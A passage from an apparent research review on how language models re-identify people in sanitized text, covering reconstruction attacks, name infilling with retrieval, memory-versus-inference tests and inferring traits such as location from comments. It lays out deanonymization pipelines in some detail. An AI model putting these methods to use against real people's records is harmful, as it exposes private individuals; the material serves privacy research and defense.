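On film reviews sanitized with an ε of 4, the attack recovered 50 percent of the replaced words, close to an estimated maximum of 52.5 percent. It still recovered 47 percent without using the rest of the sentence, so most of its success came from the replacement word and general word frequencies. A stronger model than BERT might get more from the context.

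Tong and colleagues' attack succeeded 46 percent more often than the best earlier one. For people's names in Yelp reviews sanitized with an ε of 1, the estimated maximum success rate was almost twice the earlier attack's. A developer who tested a sanitizer only with the earlier attack would have seriously underestimated the risk.

### Repairing the text with a language model

Meisenbacher and colleagues tried a simpler attack with general language models. The attacker sanitizes three texts of the same kind as the target, shows a model both versions of each, and asks it to restore the sanitized target. They tested the attack on Yelp reviews, mental health forum posts and Enron emails, using four sanitizers and models including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3.

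The restored texts were nearly always closer in meaning to the originals. That didn't always make their writers easier to identify. The researchers trained a classifier to recognize who had written each text, and compared its success before and after the repair:

- On Enron emails with weak noise, a classifier trained on ordinary emails named the right one of 28 writers 15 percent of the time. After GPT-4o mini had repaired the emails, it was right 29 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent on the originals.
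- On Yelp reviews with strong noise, a classifier adapted to the sanitizer named the right one of ten writers 74 percent of the time. After the repair, it was right only 26 percent of the time. Always naming the most frequent reviewer would be right about 17 percent of the time.

With weak noise, enough real clues remained for the model to restore some of what the sanitizer had hidden. With strong noise, it often built a fluent story around the wrong words and replaced traces of the writer's style with its own. Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore suggest that data owners could apply strong noise, test several models for repairing the text, and publish only the rewritten versions. This also hides the exact length of the original. But on forum posts with strong noise, the rewriting lowered a classifier's accuracy at sorting posts by mental health problem from 63 to 54 percent.

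In theory, rewriting can't weaken the formal guarantee, because the output of any computation on differentially private text remains differentially private. As with the data-processing inequality, this reasoning doesn't hold if the model saw the original text during training, because the model can then add information that the sanitized version no longer contains. Meisenbacher and colleagues warn that this may have affected their results, since all three datasets are public.

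That exception probably accounts for most of the success in another experiment. In *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked models to restore Wikipedia passages that a word-level sanitizer had scrambled with an ε of 12. Llama 2 recovered at least one missing detail in 72 percent of the passages, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 94 percent. Pang and colleagues had chosen passages that the models had probably seen in training.

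One of Pang and colleagues' examples, with stronger noise, describes the 2014 Eurovision Song Contest. The scrambled version called it the 31st contest and no longer mentioned Copenhagen, yet GPT-4 restored the correct number, 59th, and the city. Claude 3 Opus added the dates of the semi-finals and the names of the presenters, which weren't in the original passage. Pang and colleagues attribute the models' success to having seen the original text. The experiment shows that sanitizing a text offers little protection against a model that has already memorized it, but it gives little evidence of how well models could restore private notes they have never seen.

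### What a model learns from the replacements

A model trained on text with placeholders learns to predict them and, as Furukawa and Oprea found, may go on writing them when a user needs a real detail. Identifiers that the sanitizer missed also stand out to such a model. *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings* reports an early demonstration with word embeddings, lists of numbers that a program learns for each word from the words around it. Embeddings trained on de-identified consultation notes could expose patients' names that the sanitizer had missed. The paper recommends replacing names with false ones instead of removing them. The model can still memorize a missed name, but a reader can't be sure that any particular name is real.

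With surrogates, the model learns false statements instead of placeholders. It might learn from Ruth's note that Helen Marsh is a lighthouse keeper from Westry. If the program draws new surrogates for every note, few of these statements appear often enough for the model to learn them well. But a program that keeps surrogates consistent across a corpus may replace one doctor's name with the same false name in 5,000 notes. The model can then learn a detailed and mostly accurate profile of that doctor under the false name. One note in which the program missed the real name could be enough to connect that name to the profile.

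Shifted dates can teach a model false history. If a hospital moves a patient's dates back by several years, a note about a Covid vaccination may carry a date in 2018. A model trained on many such notes could become less reliable about when the vaccines appeared. A reader who knows the right year could use the impossible date to estimate how far the hospital moved the patient's dates.

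## Guessing masked names and places: inference or memory

When a model fills a masked gap correctly, it may have inferred the answer from the surrounding text or recalled it from training. Published success rates range from under 1 percent to more than 90 percent, mainly because researchers have given models very different access to the answers. The highest rates come from tests on celebrities and from tests in which the attacker could look up the original document. Models recover some well-known places but hardly any names of private individuals when the text was almost certainly not in their training data.

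### Naming celebrities from masked descriptions

In *Man vs the machine in the struggle for effective text anonymisation*, Patsakis and Lykousas (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to identify 20 celebrities, including Adele and Mick Jagger, from 1,080 short anonymised descriptions. The descriptions came from an earlier study, in which 200 participants wrote them and a program called Textwash replaced names, dates, places, pronouns and other telling details with tags. Patsakis and Lykousas deleted the tags before giving the descriptions to GPT-3.5.

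The model was right 72.6 percent of the time, and 79.7 percent after a second guess at the ones it had missed. Human readers in the earlier study had named 26 percent. The model kept confusing J. K. Rowling with the singer Sam Smith, which revealed that eight descriptions in the data were filed under the wrong name.

False details gave only partial protection because they didn't disguise a famous career. When Patsakis and Lykousas filled the gaps with invented names, ages and jobs, the model at first identified nobody and flagged that a ten-year-old was unlikely to be married with two children. After they told it that some details might be false, it named the right celebrity 50 percent of the time.

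Patsakis and Lykousas chose celebrities because GPT-3.5's training data probably included text about them. They were modeling a threat in which two companies share some clients and exchange anonymized files. One company trains a model on its own client records, then uses it to identify people in the other company's files. The celebrities stand in for the shared clients, whose records the model was trained on. The 72.6 percent result is therefore little evidence of how well a model could identify people who were not in its training data.

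### Swiss rulings with and without the news

Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, worked with the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which masks people's names in the rulings it publishes. They had several models guess the masked names in 7,673 rulings from 2019, and the court checked the plausible guesses. The models identified one person, and the correct guess came from small models trained on legal text. GPT-4, which they tried on only 50 rulings, kept answering that the person was not in the text. That may reflect OpenAI's privacy training more than a lack of ability.

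The results changed when the model could read the news. Nyffenegger and colleagues had identified the people in seven rulings by hand, using details such as the sentence or the case number. They gathered about 100 newspaper articles on each case, mixed in 1,000 unrelated ones, and automated the search:

1. GPT-3.5 summarized the ruling, keeping the facts that a newspaper would be likely to report.
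2. A search program found the five newspaper passages closest in meaning to the summary.
3. GPT-4 read the summary and the passages and named the person.

GPT-4 identified five of the seven people, one by full name. Without the articles, no model identified any of them. Seven cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the researchers had picked them because identification was possible. But no single article was enough to identify a person, so the model had to combine facts from several.

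Nyffenegger and colleagues also masked the names in 10,000 Wikipedia biographies. GPT-4's five guesses included at least part of the right name for 71 percent of the people. This scoring is generous, since "Max Orwell" would count as a match for "George Orwell".

Another experiment tested whether models depended on Wikipedia's exact wording. Five other models averaged 35 percent on the original text and 33 percent on a paraphrase. They were therefore mostly using information about the person, which they could have learned from many pages, rather than continuing a stored copy of one page.

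### Looking up the missing words

In *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) give a model a collection of documents to search. For each masked document, one program selects the 100 most relevant documents, and another finds the passages most likely to contain the missing words. A language model reads those passages and fills the gap. The process continues until no gaps remain.

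They varied what the collection contained. The table shows how often a model with 335 million weights restored the exact words.

| What the attacker could search | Wikipedia biographies | European court judgments | Synthetic clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | 1% | 18% |
| General background | 8% | 11% | 19% |
| Background and the other original documents | 10% | 14% | 42% |
| All of these and the original of the masked document | 80% | 66% | 91% |

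The 80 percent highlighted in the paper's summary comes from the last row, where the attacker already has the unmasked biography and doesn't need to guess. That row measures how well the programs find the original and copy from it. Only the first two rows approximate the situation of someone who has just the masked document and public sources.

Even the second row overstates what most attackers could recover from the court judgments. The general background included 28,569 legal summaries, reports and case notices, and also three articles per case that a language model had written from the original judgment. Some real cases get press coverage, but few attackers would find three articles about every case.

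The averages also mix easy gaps with hard ones. With nothing to search, the model restored 48 percent of the plain numbers in the clinical notes but only 0.2 percent of people's names and none of the places. In the Wikipedia biographies, it restored 51 percent of words like "first" and "second" and 0.8 percent of names. General background raised the rate for names to 1.8 percent in the biographies and 1.3 percent in the court judgments.

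Filling the gaps didn't help much with identification either. Charpentier and Lison trained a second model to choose the right person from the 127 in the court cases. It was right 5.5 percent of the time on the masked judgments and 7.1 percent after the first model filled the gaps using general background, compared with 0.8 percent for a random choice.

Charpentier and Lison's October 2025 follow-up, *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, attacked the same 127 judgments with Qwen3, a newer model with 4 billion weights. It tested two ways to improve the guesses. The first was to fill the gaps in order of the model's confidence, starting with the highest, because each filled gap can be a clue to the next. The second was to repeat the process in different orders and add up the probabilities for each answer. If two runs chose Ankara with probabilities of 0.4 and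 0.3, and a third chose Izmir with 0.6, Ankara would win by 0.7 to 0.6.

They also compared the ordinary model with a version trained to reason before answering, which took about 25 times as long. The table gives each version's best results.

| What the attacker could search | Ordinary version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| General background | 14.5% | 15.3% |
| The original judgments too | 48.7% | 57.2% |

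Reasoning helped most when the answer was already in the collection, so it seems to have made the model better at finding and using the right passage. The model restored only 5 to 7.5 percent of direct identifiers, such as names and case numbers, when it had general background, which again included articles generated from the judgments. It restored up to 81.5 percent when it had the original judgments.

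### Does the success come from memory?

Ochs and Habernal argue that all these attacks make sanitization look weaker than it is, because the model had memorized the hidden details or could find them in public sources. This objection applies more to some of the studies than to others.

When a model guesses the celebrities behind masked descriptions, its score depends partly on which celebrities it tends to name first. Ochs and Habernal showed that ChatGPT could name Emma Watson from a few keywords in a masked description of an outspoken feminist actress known for a film franchise. They also pointed out that the description would fit Angelina Jolie. If the test had been about Jolie, the same guess would have counted as a failure, and the sanitizer would have looked safer even though its output was the same.

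They misreport the success rate as 59 percent, but the mistake doesn't affect the objection. That figure seems to come from a further test, in which Patsakis and Lykousas deleted more identifying words from the 784 descriptions GPT-3.5 had recognized. The model still recognized 59 percent of them.

Ochs and Habernal say that masking a Swiss ruling can't protect a name that newspapers have already printed. But the ruling may contain details the newspapers didn't print, such as a medical history or a family dispute. Someone who matches the ruling to the news coverage learns those details about a named person, and the EDPB's test allows for an attacker who searches the web. The seven cases are therefore good evidence that masking may not keep a person anonymous, even though they are poor evidence that a model can infer a name from a ruling.

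Memory explains less of what Charpentier and Lison found. They acknowledge that their models may have seen the biographies and judgments on the web before the test. But if the models had remembered many of the judgments, they should have restored some names without any documents to search. Without them, the smaller model restored 1 percent of the masked details and none of the direct identifiers, so most of its later success must have come from the documents it was given.

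Those documents can also reveal a masked name that was already public. In one Polish case, the model restored the name of the government's representative, J. Wołąsiewicz, once it could search other judgments. Ochs and Habernal note that Wołąsiewicz was a public official who appeared in several cases. The model got the private applicant's name wrong every time, even when the original judgment was in the collection.

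The objection also applies to the names that Lukas and colleagues reconstructed, since their models had trained on the unmasked court cases and reconstructed no names when trained on scrubbed ones. It could also explain how a model built by Morris and colleagues sometimes identified people from Wikipedia biographies with 95 percent of the words masked. Morris and colleagues thought memorization unlikely, but their model had trained on Wikipedia and then again on biographies. Ochs and Habernal suspect that the model recognized the sentence structure.

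### New travel videos and old court notices

To reduce the role of memory, Ochs and Habernal looked for text that a model was unlikely to have seen. They attacked it with gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model whose weights OpenAI released on 5 August 2025. One set of texts contained transcripts of 41 travel videos uploaded to YouTube after that date. Each video had fewer than 100 views, which made it less likely that the model had trained on earlier videos from the same channel.

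The other set was 28 notices that Czech courts had posted online in October 2018. The courts remove the links to such notices within 30 days, but the files were still on the server, and Ochs and Habernal came across their addresses by chance. They translated the notices into English, then used Presidio and a named entity recognizer to mask personal details and the names of organizations, as they did in the first set. The model listed any clues it could find and made three guesses at each gap, with only exact matches counted as correct.

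| Masked detail | Travel videos | Czech notices |
|---|---|---|
| All details | 19.1% | 5.5% |
| Places | 19.4% | 11.9% |
| Organizations | 13.9% | 3.7% |
| People | 15.5% | 0.8% |
| Nationalities, religions and political groups | 29.4% | 0% (two cases) |

The recovery rate for people in the videos is misleading because most of the names the model restored belonged to public or religious figures, such as Buddha and Monty Python, whose names the sanitizer had also masked. When the video makers introduced themselves, the model failed to recover their names.

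In the Czech notices, the model correctly guessed about two of the 243 masked names, or 0.8 percent. Ochs and Habernal trace these successes to a sentence certifying a copy of the original, which appeared three times in one document. The sanitizer masked the name twice but missed it the third time, so the model could copy it. On this evidence, the model did not infer any of the private names in the notices.

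The model restored more than half the details in one video and 36 percent in one court notice, but none in 10 of the videos and 11 of the notices. The average can therefore be low even when the model restores a large share of the details in a few documents.

### How a gift shop gave away New York

One of the videos shows a family's trip to New York. The sanitizer masked 17 details, including every mention of the city's full name, but it left in the text "the I Love NY gift shop," "giant billboards and crowds of people everywhere," and a remark that a shop smelled of chocolate.

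The model got the city from the shop's name. The billboards and crowds then suggested Times Square, and the chocolate suggested M&M's World, a large candy store. The table shows some of the guesses.

| Hidden detail | The model's three guesses | Exact match? |
|---|---|---|
| New York (first mention) | New York City, NYC, Manhattan | No |
| New York (last mention) | NYC, New York, Manhattan | Yes |
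| Times Square | Central Park, Times Square, Brooklyn Bridge | Yes |
| M&M's | M&M's World, Godiva, Lindt | No |
| The person introducing the video | Mom, Emily, Sarah | No |
| A child | Kid, Baby, Girl | No |

The model produced an exact match for five of the 17 gaps. It came close enough on two more that a reader would have learned the answer, so the scoring understates what the model revealed about places. It recovered the name in none of the four gaps that hid a family member's name, and a description of Times Square does not make one first name much more likely than another.

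Ochs and Habernal count the model's knowledge of New York as a remaining form of leakage, because it had learned from other pages what Times Square looks like. That definition seems too broad. The model had not seen this family's video. It inferred where the family had been by combining general knowledge with a clue in the prompt that sanitization had missed, as a person who knew New York could have done. A model stripped of all general knowledge for the test couldn't interpret the clues.

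The celebrity test differs because the model had already learned the facts about the person it had to identify. In a test of inference, the attacker may know about cities, courts and diseases, but should not have seen text about the people whose details the sanitizer hid.

### Why common names inflate the score

When gpt-oss-120b had no clues, it guessed common names such as Jan Novák, which did not appear in the Czech notices. But suppose a court masks 1,000 names, and 12 of them match one of the model's three usual guesses. A program that always gives those three guesses would score 1.2 percent without reading the text, which is more than the model scored on people in the real notices.

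By this measure, Jan Novák has a higher privacy risk than someone with a rare name, even though his name identifies him less well, which Ochs and Habernal call paradoxical. Places have the same problem: a model that answered "Prague" for every gap in the Czech notices would get some right, so part of the 11.9 percent for places may come from the city's size. Accepting partial matches and allowing extra guesses makes lucky hits more frequent, so Nyffenegger and colleagues also calculated the score from always guessing the most common English names.

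One remedy is to ask the model for its guess before it sees the document. Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, compare π, the probability the model gives to the true answer without the text, with p, the probability it gives after reading it. Their score is

(p − π) / (1 − π)

with any result below zero counted as zero. If the model gives Jan Novák a probability of 4 percent both before and after reading, the score is zero even if he is its top guess. If the text raises the probability of a person's true sex from 50 to 90 percent, the score is 0.8, because the text has closed four-fifths of the distance to certainty.

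The score can also overstate privacy. Duong and colleagues swapped words that revealed a patient's sex in medical case descriptions, replacing "she" with "he" and "husband" with "wife". The model became confidently wrong about most patients, so this method scored as the most private of the eight versions compared. Yet the swapped words carried the same information as the originals. When Duong and colleagues told the model about the swap, the average probability it gave to the true sex rose from 25 to 77 percent.

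Multiple choice is another way to control for common answers. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) describes a test in which one private value is missing from a statement and the attacker chooses among four values of the same kind, such as four names. The wrong options come from other cases. Recognizing that the gap needs a name doesn't help the attacker, and a random choice is right 25 percent of the time.

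### Telling memory from inference

A tester can distinguish inference from memory by ruling out one of them. One way is to use text the model cannot have seen before, so that a correct answer must come from clues in the text, wider knowledge or luck. The other is to use a prompt with no useful clues, so that a correct answer must come from memory or luck.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, took the second approach and found that researchers can also mistake inference for memory. They tested models with up to 13 billion weights on email addresses and phone numbers from the models' training data, in 32 languages. Given the preceding 100 tokens, the largest model correctly completed 1.1 percent of the email addresses and 0.2 percent of the phone numbers.

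Most of these successes needed little memory. When a model got an email address right, the prompt already contained a string matching about 90 percent of it on average, compared with 50 percent when the model got it wrong. Anyone who sees the name Anna Berg and a company's web address can guess that her email address begins with "anna.berg". Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When Luo and colleagues counted only prompts that had little overlap with the answer, the success rate fell to nearly zero.

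Some apparent memorization is real. The Pythia models in *LLM-PBE* completed real email addresses but almost no made-up ones, which guessing from a name can't explain. Memory and inference can look alike, so a test has to rule one of them out.

Testing a model on text published after its release rules out memory of that text, but not of older facts repeated in it. A new video about Buddha, for example, still contains a name the model may have memorized. Synthetic records avoid real people. *Privasis* (2026) tests sanitizers on such records by asking gpt-oss-120b to guess values missing from the sanitized text. But Ochs and Habernal warn that a model generating records of American patients may name many of them James Smith, and a similar model attacking the records may guess that name for the same reason. Synthetic records may also lack the links between a person's details that make inference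 possible in real ones.

Ochs and Habernal conclude that a reliable test needs real private documents, which outside researchers can rarely get. They asked their university's ethics board for permission to use leaked documents. The board refused because the people concerned had not consented, because a successful attack could expose others, and because it thought synthetic data might be enough.

Hospitals can do such tests on their own records. The borough predictions by Jiang and colleagues came close to such a test, since memory of the test patients' notes can't explain why the predictions succeeded. Their result answers the objection for broad traits such as borough, but not for names. The complaint about transparency remains, because other researchers can't check results on notes the hospital can't share.

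### Masked financial news

Many financial researchers mask company names when they test whether a model can predict share prices from old news, because the model may remember what happened next. According to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that masking and instructions to ignore later events did not stop models from recalling past financial figures.

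In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) masked company names, stock symbols, people, dates and price movements in news about large American companies from July 2024 to July 2026. They then asked models to pick the company from four in the same sector. Three commercial models were right 62 to 74 percent of the time and a model with downloadable weights was right 32 percent of the time, compared with a baseline of 28 percent.

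This task is much easier than naming a company without a list. It also doesn't separate inference from memory, because all the models were released after the latest news story and may have trained on some of the stories. A model could identify the company by recalling the story or by inferring it from the product the story mentions. Both methods can draw on plenty of public information about a company, which is not the case for a private person.

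With less information, models do far worse. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), ten leading models received the masked data that a trading program would use and tried to identify the stock and the date. The best model included the right stock among its five guesses 10.2 percent of the time. No model identified both the stock and the date (within seven trading days) more than 1.5 percent of the time. Both rates were close to chance.

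Rewriting the text can also prevent recognition. Mullins and colleagues had one model mask and paraphrase a news article until another model could no longer identify the company. In a sample of more than 500,000 articles, ChatGPT and other models then did no better than chance at identifying the company. For articles in which the company stayed hidden, a model classified the tone of the rewritten and original versions the same way more than 90 percent of the time. This may be harder with a private person's story, because the details that identify a patient may be the ones a researcher needs.

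Masking can lower a model's accuracy by removing useful information, so a drop in accuracy is not by itself evidence that the model had been using memory. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, had GPT-4o mini predict cuts in companies' credit ratings from transcripts of calls with investors. The calls took place after the model's knowledge cutoff, so it could not have remembered the outcomes. It still predicted better from the original transcripts than from the masked ones. For example, a plan to lay off 10,000 workers may be a bad sign at a struggling retailer and a good one at a profitable technology company, and masking the company's name and the number of workers hides that difference.

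Wu and colleagues then added calls from before the cutoff. If the model had been relying on memorized outcomes, its predictions should have been more accurate for these earlier calls, but the study found little sign of that. The same comparison would work for masked names and places. A tester could mask them in similar documents from before and after a model's cutoff. If the model restored more of them in the earlier documents, that would suggest memory, provided the two sets were equally hard to guess.

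## Inferring traits a writer never states

A model that can't guess a stranger's name from their writing may still guess roughly how old they are and where they live. Many people share an age or a location, and people of different ages and places tend to write about different things in different words. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight traits: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. For traits that human readers could work out, GPT-4's first guess matched theirs 85.5 percent of the time.

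### Eight traits from Reddit comments

The 5,814 comments dated from 2012 to early 2016 and came from 381 forums where people often mention personal details. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and recording every trait they could identify. They rated each label from 1 to 5 for how certain they were and for how hard it was to find, and could use a search engine for the hardest ones. Unlike the models, they also saw forum names, such as r/Houston.

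Each model made three guesses per trait, and a guessed age counted as correct if it was within five years of the writer's actual age. The 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 got 51 percent right on the first guess, and the 70-billion-weight version got 66 percent. At least one of GPT-4's three guesses was right 95.2 percent of the time.

These rates cover only 1,066 labels, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible for 520 people with eight traits each. For the rest, the human readers found no clue or were too unsure. Nobody asked the Reddit users themselves, so a "correct" answer is one that agrees with a human reader.

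*A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduces SynthPAI, a test with known answers. GPT-4 generated profiles of 300 fictional people, and language models playing them wrote 7,823 comments that hinted at their traits without stating them. Human participants could tell these comments from real ones only 51.9 percent of the time. The traits that human labelers inferred from the comments matched the profiles 83 percent of the time, so some of the labels on the real Reddit comments are probably wrong too.

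GPT-4 scored 76 percent on SynthPAI, the highest of 18 models. The test included only traits that a human had confirmed from the comments, so it left out cases with no usable clue.

| Trait | GPT-4 on real Reddit comments | GPT-4 on SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 98% | 93% |
| Place of birth | 93% | 88% |
| Relationship status | 92% | 79% |
| Location | 86% | 80% |
| Age | 78% | 69% |
| Occupation | 72% | 74% |
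| Education | 68% | 73% |
| Income | 63% | 67% |

The figure for location is more impressive than the one for sex, because the model could name any place in the world. Most Reddit users at the time were men, so always answering "male" would have scored well above 50 percent. In a fairer test, using Twitter profiles divided equally between men and women, Staab and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly identified the sex of 1,715 of 1,900 writers, or 90 percent, without special training for the task. The best purpose-built system in a 2018 competition on similar profiles had reached 82 percent.

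The Reddit comments were old enough to have been in the models' training data, so the researchers checked for memorization by giving several models the openings of 720 long comments to continue. The close matches were text that appears all over the internet, such as famous jokes and web addresses. GPT-4 therefore seems to have inferred the traits from the comments in its prompt.

### How one comment gives away a city

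This invented comment contains no place name:

> Wee one's off school the morra, so I'll be on the glider at half seven with a box of fifteens for the office.

"Wee" and "the morra" (tomorrow) suggest Scotland or Northern Ireland. Fifteens are a Northern Irish treat, which makes Scotland less likely. The Glider is a bus service in Belfast. A sanitizer that looks for names, places and times might mask "half seven" and leave everything else.

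The dialect and the treat mostly show where the writer grew up, and both could still appear in the writer's comments after moving to Toronto. Taking the Glider to work shows where the writer lives now. The comment also suggests that the writer is a parent of working age with an office job.

Similar clues can reveal other traits. In one example from *Beyond Memorization*, a writer mentions finishing school in Switzerland and then having to complete "RS" before university. RS is basic military training, which is compulsory only for Swiss men, so the writer is probably male.

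Staab and colleagues also tested how many of these clues a commercial sanitizer removes. They ran the comments through Microsoft's Azure language service and masked every name, place, organization, date, age and number it detected, even when its confidence was only 40 percent. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86 to 55 percent on these comments, and from 80 to about 50 percent on SynthPAI. Some of the remaining success may come from places the tool missed, as in the clinical tests.

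The sanitizer worked best on traits that people had stated openly. For the easiest labels, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85 to 44 percent. For labels that a human had needed some reasoning to infer, it fell only from 78 to 64 percent. The drop was even smaller for the hardest labels, at 7.7 percentage points, but there were only 13 of those, so this is a difference of one answer.

### Results from newer models

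Scores for models newer than GPT-4 are hard to compare because researchers count different answers as correct. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o scored 71 percent on SynthPAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68 percent. In *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o scored 89 percent on a selection of the same data, but the scoring was looser. For example, if the right answer is a city, naming the right country can count as correct.

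Khan and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on the real comment histories of 208 Reddit users who had given their age and sex in a tag beside their username. These self-reported labels are more reliable than a reader's judgment. The researchers removed comments that stated either trait directly. Given a user's whole history, the model was right about 92 percent of the time, though an age range counted as correct if it contained the real age.

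The researchers then built a program that records which comments support each guess. It was right 85 percent of the time and typically cited about 3 percent of a user's comments. With those comments alone, GPT-4o was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 7.5 percent for the same number of random comments. A guess at a user's sex should be right about half the time, so the model must usually have given no usable answer with random comments.

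Removing the cited comments lowered the program's success much more than removing random ones. A user could therefore reduce the risk considerably by editing a few comments. But the gap between 52 and 85 percent suggests that the other 97 percent of the comments also contain clues.

Accuracy also depends on the trait. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), GPT-5.2 Thinking inferred details about people from their own chats. Its inferences about where they lived got high accuracy scores 67 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for inferences about their families.

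More recent models can also leave clues in replies meant to protect someone's privacy. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI assistants an invented user's history containing signs of one sensitive trait, such as diabetes, pregnancy or a religion. Each assistant then answered a routine message on the user's behalf, for example to book a hotel. A separate model read the reply and made three guesses at the trait.

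When told to protect the user's privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the sensitive trait in less than 1 percent of cases, but a reader model still guessed it from their replies in 25, 16 and 16 percent of cases. For example, an assistant might ask for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies without mentioning diabetes. The researchers had already subtracted from these rates the cases in which the reader guessed the trait from replies written without the sensitive history. They counted a case as a leak if any of five replies revealed the trait, so the rate for a single reply would be lower.

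### Rewriting until the guesses fail

A sanitizer can use the same ability to find the clues it needs to remove. In *Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) had one model guess a writer's traits and explain which words revealed them. Another model edited those words, and the first model then guessed again from the edited text. The table shows how this might work on the invented comment.

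| Text | The model's guess |
|---|---|
| Wee one's off school the morra, so I'll be on the glider at half seven with a box of fifteens for the office. | Belfast, because of "glider" |
| Wee one's off school the morra, so I'll be on the bus at half seven with a box of fifteens for the office. | Northern Ireland, because of "fifteens" and "the morra" |
| My youngest is off school tomorrow, so I'll be on the bus at half seven with some biscuits for the office. | Britain or Ireland, because of "half seven" and "biscuits" |

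On 426 of the Reddit profiles, GPT-4 guessed 86.7 percent of the traits correctly from the original comments and 66.3 percent after the Azure tool had masked them. After three rounds of rewriting by GPT-4, it guessed 45.3 percent correctly, and after five rounds, 41.6 percent. Five rounds of rewriting without the guesses protected the writers less than two rounds with them.

As in the example, rewriting hid cities much better than countries. When the label was a city, the attacker was right 25 percent of the time after Azure's masking and 1 percent after three rounds of rewriting. When it was a country, the rates were 59 and 46 percent. Spelling, vocabulary and topics can all suggest a country, and changing all of them would leave little of the original comment.

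Rewriting changed the meaning of the comments, but less than masking did. Staab and colleagues asked 50 people to rate both kinds of text. On a scale from 0 to 1, masked comments scored 0.47 for keeping the original meaning. Rewritten comments scored 0.79 after one round and 0.67 after three. Raters found 93 percent of the rewritten comments usable in place of the originals, compared with 37 percent of the masked ones.

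In the main test, GPT-4 both rewrote the text and made the final guesses. A different model might detect clues that GPT-4 misses, and an attacker with background knowledge about the writer could do even better. Some sanitizers add word-level noise, which puts a mathematical limit on what a reader can infer, but rewriting provides no such limit.

Yan and colleagues refined the method with a program called TRACE, which gives the editing model a list of the words a small model attends to most when it guesses a trait, and a step-by-step explanation of the guess. On SynthPAI, with GPT-4o as the editor, ordinary rewriting lowered GPT-4o's accuracy at guessing traits from 71 to 42 percent, and TRACE lowered it to 34. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 68 to 44 percent with ordinary rewriting and to 35 with TRACE, so the protection also works against a model that had no part in the editing. On an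 older set of synthetic comments, TRACE and ordinary rewriting did about equally well against GPT-4o.

TRACE's effect varied by trait. In a test with a smaller attacker, Llama 2, it reduced accuracy from 74 to 7 percent for location but only from 51 to 41 percent for income. Accuracy for sex fell from 79 to 53 percent. Pushing it well below 50 percent would add no protection, because an attacker could reverse the model's answers.

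Sometimes a writer wants readers to know a trait. Someone asking how to get a toddler to sleep can't hide that they look after a child. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, therefore had the model work out each text's purpose and keep the details that served it. On SynthPAI, the rewritten text scored 0.92 for usefulness, compared with 0.72 for ordinary rewriting, but an attacker inferred 41 percent of the traits, compared with 33 percent. On another set of Reddit-style text, the new method did slightly better on privacy, with the attacker inferring 35 percent of the traits, compared with 37 percent after ordinary rewriting.

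Part of the gain in usefulness comes from how Shen and colleagues measured it. Their score is higher when the text shares more words with the original, which favors any method that makes fewer edits. The new method also kept more of the meaning, but its text on SynthPAI was no easier to read.

### Matching records by meaning

These rewriting methods target a short list of traits, while a patient's record contains many other facts that could embarrass or identify them. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, measured how much of a whole record someone could recover from a sanitized dataset if they already knew a little about the person:

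1. A language model splits each original record into claims, each stating one fact.
2. The attacker receives three of a person's claims in different words. This stands in for what they might know from social media or a conversation.
3. A search program compares each claim with the sanitized records and finds the one closest in meaning. The attacker picks the record that matches the most claims.
4. A language model compares that record with the person's original and scores how much of each original claim it still conveys.

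The last two steps compare meanings because a sanitizer can reword a fact without removing it. If a note says that a patient "lost his job in March" and the sanitized version says that he "has been out of work since spring", a search for matching words would find almost nothing. A word-based score can therefore make a dataset look safer than it is. In this study, unsanitized medical records scored 0.71 on the word-based measure, where 1 means complete privacy.

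The medical records were patient descriptions from questions based on the US medical licensing exam, so Xin and colleagues could measure usefulness by having a model answer the questions with each version of the description.

| Treatment | Right record found | Information recovered | Exam questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 85% | 69% |
| Azure's tool for removing personal details | 79% | 74% | 67% |
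| Sanitizing and paraphrasing by GPT-4o | 70% | 67% | 67% |
| Three rounds of rewriting against guesses | 54% | 47% | 62% |
| New records from a model trained on the originals | | 48% | 61% |
| The same, with differential privacy (ε = 3) | | 8% | 41% |
| Description deleted | | | 44% |

The paper emphasizes that 74 percent of the information remained after Azure's tool removed personal details. But untouched records scored only 85 percent, because the search and the scoring both make mistakes. Exam questions also rarely name the patient, so the tool had little to remove. Much of what it left was symptoms and test results, which are the reason for sharing medical records and are harmful mainly if someone can identify the patient.

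The attacker may also have known more than a real one would, because the three claims could include details an acquaintance is unlikely to know, such as normal lung sounds. When given the first three claims instead, often the patient's age, sex and main complaint, the attacker found the right record 62 percent of the time after Azure's sanitization and 39 percent after rewriting. That is still a serious risk for someone whose colleague or relative can search the dataset.

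### What a model trained on the text would learn

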